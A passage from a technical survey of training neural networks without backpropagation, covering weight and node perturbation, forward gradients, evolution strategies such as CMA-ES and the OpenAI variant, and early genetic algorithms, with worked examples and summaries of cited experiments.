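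The time needed to estimate one gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true gradient grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The formula √(n/(n + d)), where n is the number of random changes and d is the number of weights, predicts this growth. It implies that the estimate needs about nine random changes per weight. When the weights moved after every random change, the time needed to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold over the whole range of network sizes. Adding up many changes before each update greatly reduced the number of updates, which would help on devices whose memory wears out with rewriting, but it made training slower overall.

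With the network fixed at 452,000 parameters, estimating a gradient took the same time for two classes as for ten, but the time to reach 80% accuracy rose strongly as the number of classes increased. So the difficulty of a task can affect training time more than the size of the network does.

These results are evidence against using the accuracy of a gradient estimate as a stand-in for training time, but weaker evidence that training time stays flat as networks grow. An accuracy of 80% is a modest target, well below the 91.6% that both backpropagation and weight perturbation reached on a network with 255,000 parameters. Widening a network also makes the task easier. Oripov and colleagues point out that in very wide networks, training the last layer alone can be enough for high accuracy, so many of the added weights need little training. In an early version of their abstract, they wrote that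 training time "often decreases with network size". In the abstract that NIST lists for the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that it follows no simple scaling.

The experiments also counted random changes rather than operations. A forward pass through a larger network takes more operations on a digital computer, but it might take no longer on an analog chip, where all the weights act at once. The flat curve therefore describes elapsed time on an analog chip, which the study only simulated. Backpropagation was the fastest method in the simulation. The argument for the analog version is that it could run tests very quickly. At a million tests per second, a billion tests would take about 17 minutes.

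Real devices have problems that the simulation left out. Lei, Katti and colleagues (2026), in *Event-triggered Implicit Perturbation for Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of Spiking Transformers*, studied chips that compute inside their memory. A circuit that generates one random bit takes far more space than the memory cell that stores one bit of a weight. Reusing a small set of random numbers saves space but breaks the independence that makes the estimate right on average. In their tests on small images, simple reuse lowered accuracy by 9.56 percentage points. A circuit that recombined the reused numbers brought accuracy back to within about 0.1 points of software-generated randomness. A mirrored pair also requires the chip to rewrite all its weights three times, to add the noise, reverse it and restore the original values. They avoided this by leaving the stored weights alone and adding the effect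 of the noise to each layer's output.

### Forward gradients

Rounding limits how small σ can be in the two-point estimator. A computer that stores numbers to about seven significant digits cannot represent a change smaller than about 0.0000002 in a loss of 2. If σ is so small that the two losses differ by less than that, the estimated slope is zero or meaningless.

In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin and colleagues removed this problem with forward-mode differentiation, which computes the exact slope g·v in a single run, with no σ to choose. Multiplying the slope by v gives the forward gradient, (g·v)v, which the two-point estimator only approximates. The forward gradient therefore has the same noise, and every formula above applies to it with the same d.

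Baydin and colleagues nevertheless reported training a dense network of about 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits faster than with backpropagation. Computing a forward gradient and updating the weights took about 2.5 times as long as a plain forward pass, compared with 4.2 times for backpropagation. With a learning rate of 0.00002, the loss fell equally fast per step under both methods, so the forward gradient finished sooner. With a rate of 0.0002, the forward gradient reached backpropagation's best loss in about a fifth of the time.

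This seems inconsistent with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, and the learning rate probably explains it. On the round bowl, noise limits how large the learning rate can be. Far below that limit, the penalty term is tiny, and a noisy estimate makes the same average progress per step as an exact one. The experiment gave both methods the same small learning rate. Inoue used a rate 75 to 750 times larger, 0.015, for backpropagation on the same digits with a different network. Backpropagation was probably running far below its best speed, and the comparison measured only how long each step took. The prototype also saved no memory, although avoiding stored activations is one of the main reasons to use forward gradients.

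*Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) explains that as the number of parameters rises, the forward gradient points less accurately and also gets longer, so training takes bigger steps in worse directions. It proposes using several directions per step, which reduces the noise but requires more forward computation. Other methods try to shrink the space of guesses. According to *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025), these methods could gain a great deal because the gradients of neural networks tend to lie in relatively few dimensions.

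## Random changes to neuron activity

The noise in a weight perturbation estimate grows with the number of random values in each test. Node perturbation uses fewer random values because it adds noise to each neuron's summed input rather than to each weight. It then uses the result to calculate how the neuron's weights should change.

### From a neuron's sum to its weights

A neuron's error signal is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's weighted sum. As in the backward pass, the slope for a weight is the signal x entering the weight times the error signal of the neuron it feeds. Node perturbation estimates the error signals, which backpropagation computes exactly. One step on one example goes as follows.

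1. Run the network and record the loss and the signal entering every weight.
2. Run it again with a random number, of mean 0 and standard deviation σ, added to each neuron's sum.
3. For each weight, calculate

estimated slope = [(loss with the noise − loss without it) / σ²] × noise at the neuron × signal entering the weight

When the noise is small, the change in loss is the sum over all neurons of error signal times noise. Multiplying this change by one neuron's noise gives that neuron's error signal times its squared noise, plus cross terms from the other neurons. The squared noise averages σ² and the cross terms average zero, so dividing by σ² leaves the error signal, and multiplying by x gives the weight's slope. As in weight perturbation, the estimate is right on average.

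In the eight-weight network, the hidden neurons A and B have error signals of −1 and 6. Raising A's sum by 0.01 and lowering B's by 0.01 reduces the loss from 2 to 1.931, which gives estimates of −6.9 for A and 6.9 for B. Raising both sums by 0.01 gives an estimate of 5.03 for each. The two tests average −0.94 for A and 5.97 for B, close to the true values. Both neurons receive inputs of 2 and 1, so multiplying each average by these inputs estimates the slopes of four weights. Measuring the four slopes separately would take at least four tests.

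### Counting the random values

A dense layer with m inputs and k outputs has mk weights but only k sums. The noise formulas for weight perturbation also apply to node perturbation on a single example, with the number of sums in place of the number of weights. For m = k = 1,000, they give:

| | Weight perturbation | Node perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Random values per test | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Average squared error of one test, relative to the squared length of the gradient | 1,000,001 | 1,001 |
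| Cosine similarity after averaging 1,000 tests | 0.03 | 0.71 |

The advantage depends on whether the computer records a loss for each example or one loss for the whole batch. With 128 examples and separate noise for each, the layer has 128,000 noisy sums. If each example has its own loss, each loss change depends on only 1,000 random values, and one pass provides 128 tests. If the batch has a single loss, all 128,000 random values affect it. That is only about eight times fewer than the number of weights, and with 1,000 examples the two numbers are equal.

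Time steps have the same effect when a network receives only one score at the end of a run. Node perturbation needs fresh noise at each step, because constant noise would only test the effect of shifting a neuron's average input. Weight perturbation keeps the same noise throughout the run.

Layers that reuse their weights can have more sums than parameters. Oripov and colleagues list a convolutional layer with 480 parameters and 37,632 sums, although the whole network has about a million parameters and 132,000 sums. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also reuse their weights at every position in a text. A method called Dust applies node perturbation to them.

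### Learning speed in a linear network

In 2003, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how much the extra noise slows learning (*Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*). They studied a single linear layer with m inputs and k outputs. A "teacher" network of the same shape supplied the correct outputs, so a perfect solution existed. Each step used one new input drawn at random from a bell curve, and the loss was half the squared error.

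For each method, they derived the average loss after any number of steps and used it to find the learning rate that lowers the loss fastest. The last column below applies their formulas to m = k = 1,000.

| Method | Loss stops falling at a learning rate of | Fraction of the loss removed per example, at the best rate | Examples needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 2/(m + 2) | 1/m | about 700 |
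| Node perturbation | 2/((k + 2)(m + 2)) | 1/(mk) | about 700,000 |
| Weight perturbation | 2/((mk + 2)(m + 2)) | 1/(m²k) | about 700 million |

Even learning with the exact gradient slows down as m grows, because the gradient for one random example differs from the average over all examples. Node perturbation is k times slower than learning with the exact gradient, and weight perturbation is m times slower than node perturbation. In simulations with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the average of 100 runs matched the formulas.

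The slowdown is proportional to the number of random values, whereas Cauwenberghs estimated that it was proportional to the square root of that number. This removes most of the benefit of perturbing everything at once. According to the journal version, *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (2005), perturbing everything at once is faster than perturbing one value at a time, but only by a factor that does not depend on network size.

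At very small learning rates, all three methods learn equally fast. Werfel and colleagues also tested this on a small nonlinear network with two layers of weights, where the three loss curves coincided at a learning rate of 0.0004. At 0.004, weight perturbation failed to reach a low loss, and at 0.04, node perturbation failed too.

The calculation assumes a single linear layer, a separate loss for every example, and inputs that vary equally in all directions. Werfel and colleagues describe the last assumption as a kind of worst case, because real inputs often vary mainly in a few directions. They warn in the 2005 abstract that the ranking depends on the learning problem, and add that node perturbation can perform comparably to gradient descent when a network has few outputs.

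### Instability in deeper networks

In a network with several layers, noise in one layer changes the loss used to score the others. If the layers are the same size and have error signals of similar strength, the cosine similarity for each layer falls with the square root of the number of layers. This follows from a formula by Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues, whose 2022 paper *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning* analyzed linear networks with one hidden layer mathematically and simulated nonlinear networks.

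The width of the hidden layer had very little effect on learning time in the linear networks. In wide layers, the best learning rate falls with the cube root of the width, which slows learning, but the squared size of the weights entering the hidden layer grows at the same rate and cancels the slowdown. So the number of noisy sums does not determine learning time by itself.

Instability was a greater problem. Node perturbation always became unstable eventually when the correct outputs contained random noise that the network could not reproduce. Some error remains even at the best weights, so the updates never stop, and the random part of each update pushes the weights further from where they started. This drift is faster in wider layers. As the weights grow, they amplify the noise in later updates, and the loss rises again.

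Nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and a motor control task showed a similar instability. On the motor control task, gradient descent at a suitable learning rate kept lowering the error for at least 10,000 passes through the data. Rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to their previous length after every update suppressed the instability, but the updates no longer matched the gradient on average.

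*Effective Learning with Node Perturbation in Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proposed removing the correlations between the inputs to each layer, because it is hard to assign credit between two inputs that rise and fall together. According to Inoue, the 2026 revision reported much better learning in networks with several layers.

### Tasks that extend over time

Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, changed two conditions in the 2003 analysis. Their linear network processed a sequence of T steps and received one score at the end, and its inputs varied in only s independent directions, where s could be much smaller than m.

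When every trial repeated the same sequence, the two methods learned at the same speed. At the best learning rate, each removed a fraction 1/(ks + 2) of the remaining error per trial. Neither the number of weights nor the number of neurons predicts this rate. Node perturbation's final error was larger by a factor of T/s. Weight noise changes the output only in ways that the weights could learn to produce. Node perturbation adds noise to the sums, which also changes the output in ways that no setting of the weights could reproduce, and these changes disturb the score without helping the network learn.

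Weight perturbation has a different weakness. It changes every weight, even those that had no effect on the current trial, which damages what the network learned from other trials. If a task takes P different trials to cover, weight perturbation learns about P times more slowly than node perturbation. The 2003 result is the extreme case, in which each trial is a single example and P equals m.

Züge and colleagues tested the theory on three nonlinear or more realistic tasks:

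- A fixed recurrent network of 500 neurons drove two trainable outputs that had to trace a butterfly over 500 time steps. Weight perturbation improved faster at first and reached a lower final error. The recurrent network's activity had an effective dimension of only about 5, which favours weight perturbation. With extremely small noise, the two methods performed similarly.
- A recurrent network of 200 neurons had to remember one signal and report whether a second one differed. Both methods reached perfect accuracy within 2,000 trials in the median run.
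- A network with 100 hidden neurons classified handwritten digits, with one score per batch. Weight perturbation reached about 69% accuracy with one image per batch and 92% with 1,000.

Gradient descent reached 97.7% on the digit task with batches of 1,000. Weight perturbation can exceed 92%, since Inoue reached 96.8% with it in a much longer run on a network of the same shape.

These results are most relevant to animals, robots and other systems that receive one score for a long series of actions. The single score per batch was optional for image classification on an ordinary computer, where using a separate loss for every image gives node perturbation far more information from the same forward passes.

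### Local losses

Forward gradients can also use a random direction for the neurons' input sums instead of the weights. The slope along that direction, multiplied by each neuron's random number and its incoming signals, gives the node perturbation estimate. This activity-perturbed forward gradient is less noisy than the weight version for the same reason that node perturbation is less noisy than weight perturbation.

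The gradient estimate becomes even less noisy if each loss depends on fewer neurons. If a layer of 1,000 neurons is divided into ten groups of 100, each with its own loss, then each loss responds to 100 random values from that layer instead of 1,000. Noise in other layers does not affect a loss if the losses are isolated from one another. Qin and Huang credit Mengye Ren and others with reducing the noise through such local losses. However, training then no longer directly lowers the network's own loss, so a layer may do well on its local loss and still pass on signals that later layers cannot use.

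Qin and Huang used the loss of the whole network, but computed the exact gradient for its last part and used random directions only for the weights before it. In a language model whose last layer held 80% of the parameters, this reduced the total variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of 6.8. The method helps much less when most of the weights are in the earlier layers.

### Noise shaped by the inputs

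Node perturbation is efficient partly because it avoids weight changes that don't affect the loss. If a neuron's inputs are 2 and 1, raising its first weight by 0.01 and lowering its second by 0.02 leaves its sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Weight perturbation still makes random changes in that direction, which add noise to its updates.

Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026) used this observation in *An Educated Guess* to build a family of estimators. They measure the strength of a batch's inputs in each direction by summing the squares of the inputs along it, then draw weight noise whose variance in each direction is proportional to that strength raised to a power κ. If the inputs are nine times as strong in one direction as in another, κ = 0 gives both directions equal noise, which is ordinary weight perturbation, and κ = 1 gives the stronger direction nine times the variance. As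 κ approaches infinity, all the noise goes into the strongest direction.

Node perturbation is at the other end of the family. A single example has only one input direction, so in a dense layer any κ above zero puts all the noise along that direction. Each neuron's weights then change in proportion to their inputs, exactly as in node perturbation. With a whole batch and one shared loss, a larger κ makes the estimate less random but biases it towards the strong input directions.

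Züge and colleagues had already tried a hybrid that perturbs the weights but assigns credit through the resulting changes in the sums. Hübotter and colleagues show that, with one loss per batch, this hybrid has the same average update as κ = 1. It did much worse on the butterfly task than either of the methods it combines. Züge and colleagues attribute this to the importance of weak inputs in that task. Such inputs get little weight when κ is 1.

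Hübotter and colleagues trained a two-layer dense network on pictures of clothing and a six-layer convolutional network on small colour photographs, each for 250 passes through the data. Backpropagation reached 89.9% accuracy on the clothing and 83.6% on the photographs. For the perturbation methods, they perturbed one layer at a time and used a separate loss for each image where practical.

On the dense network, node perturbation and the new estimators trained identically, as the theory predicts. On the convolutional network, the κ = 1 estimator beat node perturbation by 6 percentage points with one noisy pass per step and by 10 points with 32. A convolutional filter applies the same weights across the whole image, so no change to the filter can reproduce independent noise at every position. The lead over node perturbation disappeared when SOAP, a more elaborate optimiser, replaced plain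 gradient steps. The κ = 1 estimator beat ordinary weight perturbation in every setting, by 3.5 to 15 points.

The derivation assumes that a layer's error signals have no preferred direction, which is reasonable for a randomly initialised network but may stop being true during training. Perturbing one layer at a time also multiplies the number of forward passes by up to the number of layers, so a network with a hundred layers could need a hundred times as many. Perturbing all the layers together still worked for the new estimators on both networks, but peak accuracy was lower.

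## Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies began as a way to improve engineering designs by imitating mutation and selection, whereas weight and node perturbation began as ways to estimate a gradient. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, who met as aerospace students in Berlin in 1963, developed the idea. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) dates the field to 1960s Germany.

### Parents, offspring and step size

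The simplest evolution strategy has one parent, a list of numbers such as a network's weights. In each round, the program mutates the parent by adding Gaussian noise to every number, scores the resulting offspring, and keeps the better of the two. Progress depends heavily on the noise scale σ. On a smooth slope, a tiny mutation helps about half the time but gains very little, and a very large one almost never helps. *What's an Evolution Strategy (ES)?* describes the 1/5 success rule, which says that about one mutation in five should succeed. The program can therefore raise σ when more than a fifth of recent mutations succeeded and lower it when fewer did.

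Schwefel extended the method to several parents and many offspring. In a "plus" strategy, parents compete with their offspring for a place in the next generation, so a good solution survives until better ones replace it. In a "comma" strategy, the next generation comes only from the offspring, so a parent that scored well by luck does not persist. An offspring can also combine parameters from several parents before it mutates. Some versions give each candidate its own noise scale σ and mutate that too, so useful noise scales survive along with the solutions they helped to produce.

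Even when σ is adjusted, training more weights takes more tests. According to Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, the distance to the bottom of the round bowl shrinks at best by a factor of about 1.28 for every d tests. With 10,000 weights, halving the loss therefore takes about 14,000 tests, as many as weight perturbation needs on the same bowl at its best learning rate.

### CMA-ES and the shape of the loss

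Most losses look more like a long valley than a round bowl. If the loss curves 100 times as strongly along one weight as along another, equal noise on both works badly, because a σ small enough for the steep direction progresses very slowly along the shallow one. Using ten times as much noise in the shallow direction makes the problem as easy as a round bowl. If the valley runs diagonally, raising one weight helps only when another rises with it, so the noise on the two has to be correlated. A covariance matrix describes this noise in a d-by-d table containing the variance of each weight's noise and the covariance of every pair.

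The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) builds this table from the steps that worked. One generation goes as follows.

1. Draw a small population from a bell-shaped cloud around the current centre. By default it has 10 members for ten weights and 24 for a thousand.
2. Rank the members by loss and move the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with the best counting most.
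3. Add up the centre's recent moves. If they point in similar directions, their total is longer than random wandering would produce, and σ rises. If they cancel out, σ falls.
4. Change the covariance matrix slightly so that the next generation is more likely to contain steps like the successful ones.

Hansen compares adapting the covariance matrix in CMA-ES to learning the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The covariance matrix stretches the noise along shallow directions and compresses it along steep ones, which can reduce the number of loss evaluations by orders of magnitude when curvature differs greatly between directions. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the losses, replacing every loss by its logarithm would not change the search. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still describes CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies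 for continuous problems.

The matrix is also what confines the standard form to small networks.

| Weights (d) | Entries in the matrix | Memory at 4 bytes each | Computing time per test, excluding the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 4 megabytes | 0.03 seconds |
| 79,500 (Inoue's digit network) | 6.3 billion | 25 gigabytes | 3 minutes |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 8 hours |

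The times come from Hansen's formula for a Pentium 4 processor. Modern hardware is far faster, but the time still grows with the square of d, while the time for a forward pass through a dense network grows only in proportion to d. The matrix is also slow to learn, since replacing most of its contents at the recommended settings takes roughly 4d² tests, or 4 million for a network with 1,000 weights. When the loss has a single long valley, using the record of the centre's recent moves reduces the number of tests to one proportional to d.

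### Optimising a distribution

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues argued in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) that evolution strategies, including CMA-ES, were powerful but lacked a clear derivation from first principles. They proposed optimising a probability distribution over weights, described by parameters such as its centre μ and spread σ. Training adjusts these parameters to raise the average score of networks drawn from the distribution.

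This average has a gradient even if the score of an individual network does not. Moving the centre does not change any network's score, only the probability of drawing that network. The slope of the average is therefore the average of each score times the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes. For a single weight w, drawn from a bell curve, this gives

slope for the centre = average of [score × (w − μ) / σ²]

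slope for the spread = average of [score × ((w − μ)² − σ²) / σ³]

The centre of the sampling distribution moves towards parameter values that scored well. Its standard deviation, σ, grows if high-scoring samples tend to lie more than σ from the centre and shrinks if they tend to lie closer.

Following these slopes directly fails near an optimum. The cloud has to shrink to locate it precisely, but a typical update grows in proportion to 1/σ, so a narrow cloud eventually takes a huge step and the search starts over. Wierstra and colleagues showed this by minimizing the simple function w² with 10 samples per generation. Over 1,000 runs, the median search never settled on the minimum.

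Wierstra and colleagues use the natural gradient, which limits each step by how much it changes the search distribution, instead of by how much it changes the mean μand standard deviation σ. Moving the mean by 0.1 barely affects a distribution of width 10 but shifts one of width 0.01 far outside its old range. For the mean, the correction multiplies the gradient by σ², so a typical step becomes proportional to σ. They also replaced raw scores with fixed values that depend only on rank. For problems with many weights, they kept only the variances and dropped the covariances. This takes one number per weight instead of d, the number of weights, but the distribution can no longer stretch along a diagonal valley.

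### The OpenAI version

Before 2017, according to Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, researchers thought that evolution faltered above about 10,000 parameters. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, then trained much larger networks at OpenAI with a simplified natural evolution strategy. Every weight receives noise of the same size, σ stays fixed, and only the centre moves:

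new weights = old weights + [learning rate / (nσ)] × sum of (score × noise)

Here n is the number of offspring. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 before the program multiplies it by σ and adds it to the weights. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ during training. They tested offspring in mirrored pairs and replaced the scores with ranks.

Suppose the policy for a simulated walker has two weights, 1 and 2, and σ is 0.1. The program draws two noise patterns, (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 2), and tests each with both signs, making four offspring. Each offspring's score is the distance it covers in metres. The rank scores run in equal steps from −0.5 for the worst offspring to 0.5 for the best.

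| Offspring | Noise | Weights tested | Score | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 2.05) | 12 | 0.50 |
| B | (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 1.95) | 8 | −0.50 |
| C | (−0.5, 2) | (0.95, 2.2) | 9 | −0.17 |
| D | (0.5, −2) | (1.05, 1.8) | 11 | 0.17 |

Multiplying each noise pattern by its rank score and adding up the results gives (1.17, −0.17). Dividing by nσ, which is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, gives (2.92, −0.42). With a learning rate of 0.04, the weights move to about (1.12, 1.98). The worst offspring, B, contributes as much to this update as the best, A. The program then discards all four offspring and draws new ones around the new centre.

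If B had fallen over and scored −500, it would still have ranked last, and the update would be the same. With raw scores and a learning rate of 0.01, the fall would change the updated weights from (1.125, 1.95) to about (13.8, 8.3). The drawback of ranks is that an enormous improvement counts for no more than a slight one.

Mirrored pairs remove another source of noise. If every score is 1,000 points higher, the raw rule adds 1,000 to the weight of each noise pattern, and the random patterns only partly cancel. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the population size. With mirrored pairs, each pattern cancels exactly with its negative, so this error is zero at any population size.

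Each test produces a single number to send between machines, which made the method easy to spread over a large cluster.

### A blurred score

With raw scores, the update follows the slope of the cloud's average score, not the slope at its centre. Salimans and colleagues describe this average as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original score. The blur matters most when the original score has no useful slope.

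Suppose a score is 0 when a weight w is below 1 and 1 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. At w = 0, backpropagation would return zero, and so would a finite difference with a step of 0.001. An evolution strategy with σ = 0.5 scores copies of w spread around 0. A few of them land beyond 1, and the average score is the fraction that do.

| Centre of the cloud | Original score | Original slope | Average score of the cloud | Slope of the average |
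|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The update rule gives the same slope. Of 1,000 copies centred on 0, about 23 score 1, and their noise averages about 2.4. Score times noise therefore sums to about 55, and dividing by nσ = 500 gives 0.11.

The result depends on σ. With σ = 0.1, a copy would need noise ten standard deviations above the mean to reach the jump, so in practice every copy scores 0 and the estimated slope is zero. The noise also changes where training stops. A network at w = 1 already has the highest possible score, but half of its perturbed copies fail, so training keeps increasing w until nearly all of them succeed.

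### Noisy gradient or something else

When σ is small, an evolution strategy closely approximates gradient descent with noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by comparing the estimated gradient with the exact one. For a network with 3,274,634 weights, σ = 0.002 and 10,000 offspring per update, the correlation between the two averaged 3.9%. The formula √(n/(n + d)) from weight perturbation gives the same figure if the offspring formed 5,000 mirrored pairs.

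After 2,000 updates, the evolution strategy classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, and gradient descent classified 98.69%. Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the exact gradient until its correlation with the original was 3.9%, the same as the evolution strategy's. Training with this noisy gradient gave almost the same learning curve as the evolution strategy, including the small fluctuations. This weak correlation was enough to learn the task, but each update of the evolution strategy took 10,000 forward passes, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of about three.

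For larger σ, the blur changes where training goes. Lehman, Chen and colleagues showed this on artificial problems with two weights in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They compared the OpenAI version with finite differences, which measure the slope at a single point.

| Problem | Evolution strategy with a wide cloud | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| A hill whose peak is a hole with zero reward | Centre settles in the hole (σ = 0.16) | Stops at the edge of the hole |
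| A path to high reward that keeps narrowing | Stops where too many copies fall off the path (σ = 0.12) | Follows the path to the end |
| A series of small peaks leading to the highest one | Passes over the small peaks (σ = 0.16) | Stays on the first small peak |
| A slope interrupted by a gap with zero reward | Crosses the gap (σ = 0.18) | Stops at the gap |

In the first problem, the copies surround the hole and score well on average, but the central network earns nothing, so a user who kept only that network would get the worst result. On the series of peaks, a cloud with σ = 0.002 stayed on the first peak, as finite differences did, while one with σ = 0.048 jumped from peak to peak before getting stuck on the last small one.

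Gradient descent with momentum, which keeps moving the weights in their recent direction, also crossed the gap. But when Lehman and colleagues removed the higher reward on the far side, momentum still carried the weights into the empty region. The wide cloud of copies stayed where it was because none of them had found a reward beyond the edge.

They then tested whether the preference for robust regions appears in a realistic network, using one with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks with each of three methods: the evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a policy gradient method. All the networks reached a reward of about 6,000, so differences in skill would not explain differences in robustness. The evolution strategy used σ = 0.02, while the genetic algorithm used σ = 0.00224 because larger mutations destabilised it.

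For each trained network, Lehman and colleagues made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies and averaged each copy's reward over 100 trials. The robustness score was the median copy's reward divided by the unperturbed network's reward. Networks trained with the evolution strategy scored significantly higher than those trained with the other two methods (p < 0.01). They withstood noise of 0.02 better than the genetic algorithm's networks withstood the much smaller noise used in their training.

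The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it also perturbs weights at random, but it keeps a network that scores well even if most of that network's mutated copies would fail, whereas the evolution strategy moves its centre according to how all the copies score. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though TRPO never perturbs the weights, so networks can become robust without random perturbation. The experiment covered one task, and Lehman and colleagues left open whether robustness to weight noise has practical benefits, such as tolerance of other disturbances or weights that need fewer bits.

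*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* is consistent with these results, though it appears to contradict them. Its proof compares the evolution strategy with a finite-difference formula that uses random perturbations of the same size, and both converge to the blurred slope as the population grows. Lehman and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with finite differences that use tiny perturbations, which measure the slope at a point.

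### How small σ must be

Whether a given σ is small depends on the number of weights. Noise of size σ on each of d weights moves a copy about σ√d from the centre. With σ = 0.02, that distance is 0.6 for 1,000 weights, 20 for a million and 632 for a billion.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, a study of evolution strategies for very large networks, proved what this means for the update. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the average update converges to the ordinary gradient. They distinguish three regimes:

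- When σ shrinks faster than 1/√d (for example, σ = 1/d), the copies get ever closer to the centre and the blur stops mattering.
- When σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the copies stay at a constant distance. The update converges to a limit that can differ from the gradient, because it may still include the effects of third and higher odd derivatives.
- When σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, or stays fixed, the update grows without limit for some smooth functions.

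The third derivative matters because it describes how curvature changes from place to place. Constant curvature has no effect on the slope of the blurred score. Blurring w², for instance, gives w² + σ², which has the same slope everywhere. An example with changing curvature is a score equal to the first weight times the sum of the squares of all the others. Its slope for the first weight is that sum of squares. Blurring adds σ² for each of the other weights, so the slope rises by σ²(d − 1). With a million weights and a sum of squares of 1, the slopes are:

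| σ | Distance of a typical copy from the centre | Exact slope | Slope of the blurred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 101 |

Most functions are less extreme, so the regimes do not give a threshold for a particular network. In the digit experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the typical copy was at a distance of about 3.6 from the centre, and the evolution strategy still behaved like a noisy gradient. In practice, according to Sarkar and colleagues, people tune σ together with the learning rate to keep training stable.

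The theorem rests on three assumptions. Within some fixed distance of the current weights, the score must have a gradient whose rate of change is bounded by a constant that does not grow with d. Farther away, the score may have jumps, but neither it nor its gradient may grow faster than a polynomial. The lengths of the weight vector and of the gradient at the current weights must not grow with d. Sarkar and colleagues argue that these conditions cover essentially all objectives in modern machine learning, and that suitable scaling of the initial weights can satisfy the last one. They state the conditions for randomly initialised weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network will still meet them after long training.

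Shrinking σ this way also removes the benefits of a wide cloud. In the step example, with the weight at 0 and the jump at 1, the update would converge to the exact slope, which is zero. The theorem concerns the average over an unlimited number of offspring, and with a limited population the estimate still has the random error of weight perturbation, however small σ is.

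## Genetic algorithms

Unlike an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm has no central network. The networks that score best survive as individuals and become the parents of the next generation.

1. Run every network in the population on the task and score it.
2. Choose the parents. The simplest rule, truncation selection, keeps the best few and discards the rest. Other rules pick parents at random but favour the better networks.
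3. Make children by crossover, mutation or both. In crossover, a child takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another.
4. Copy the best network into the new population unchanged. This optional step, elitism, ensures that a bad mutation cannot destroy the best network found so far.

In the walker example, offspring A, B, C and D covered 12, 8, 9 and 11 metres. A genetic algorithm that keeps the best two would keep A, with weights (1.1, 2.05), and D, with weights (1.05, 1.8). Crossover could take the first weight from A and the second from D, giving (1.1, 1.8), and mutation would then add a little noise. B and C would not affect the new weights, whereas the evolution strategy used all four offspring to move its centre to about (1.12, 1.98).

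Truncation selection depends only on which networks score above the cut, so, like the rank scores of an evolution strategy, it ignores how large the differences between scores are. A mediocre network with one lucky score also survives, because no averaging reduces the effect of luck.

### An early win over backpropagation

Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, compared a genetic algorithm with backpropagation on a practical problem: deciding whether a line in a sonar image was of a type that interested them. The network took four measurements of the line and had hidden layers of 7 and 10 neurons and one output. It had 126 weights, including a bias for each neuron, and the training set had 236 examples.

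Montana and Davis used a population of 50 networks. Mutation picked two neurons and added random numbers to all the weights entering them, and crossover copied all of each neuron's incoming weights from one parent or the other. They reasoned that the weights entering a neuron work as a group, and in their tests this form of mutation worked better than changing weights scattered across the network. They ran the genetic algorithm for 10,000 iterations and backpropagation for 5,000, because a backpropagation iteration takes more than twice as much computation. The genetic algorithm reached a lower error.

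Montana and Davis thought backpropagation was getting trapped in local minima, valleys in the loss that are not the deepest. Mutation and crossover can jump from one valley to another, so they expected genetic algorithms to cope better as problems grew. Their experiment could not test this expectation. It used ten thousand tests, about 80 for every weight. At the same ratio, Inoue's digit network, with 79,500 weights, would need over six million tests, each on the whole training set. The comparison also favoured the genetic algorithm. Montana and Davis had refined it through several experiments on the same data, while backpropagation ran with a single learning rate, and they measured the error only on the training examples.

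Cantú-Paz and Kamath complain in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinations of Evolutionary Algorithms and Neural Networks* that researchers had tested most such combinations on only a few data sets, and that many had measured performance on the training data or drawn conclusions without proper statistical tests. According to *Training of Neural Networks by means of Genetic Algorithms*, which disputes the claim, Whitley argued in 1991 that genetic algorithms could not effectively train networks whose weights took more than 300 bits to encode, which is fewer than 40 weights at 8 bits each. Whitley thought this was because one network can have many different representations, which is a problem for crossover.

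### Two good parents and a bad child

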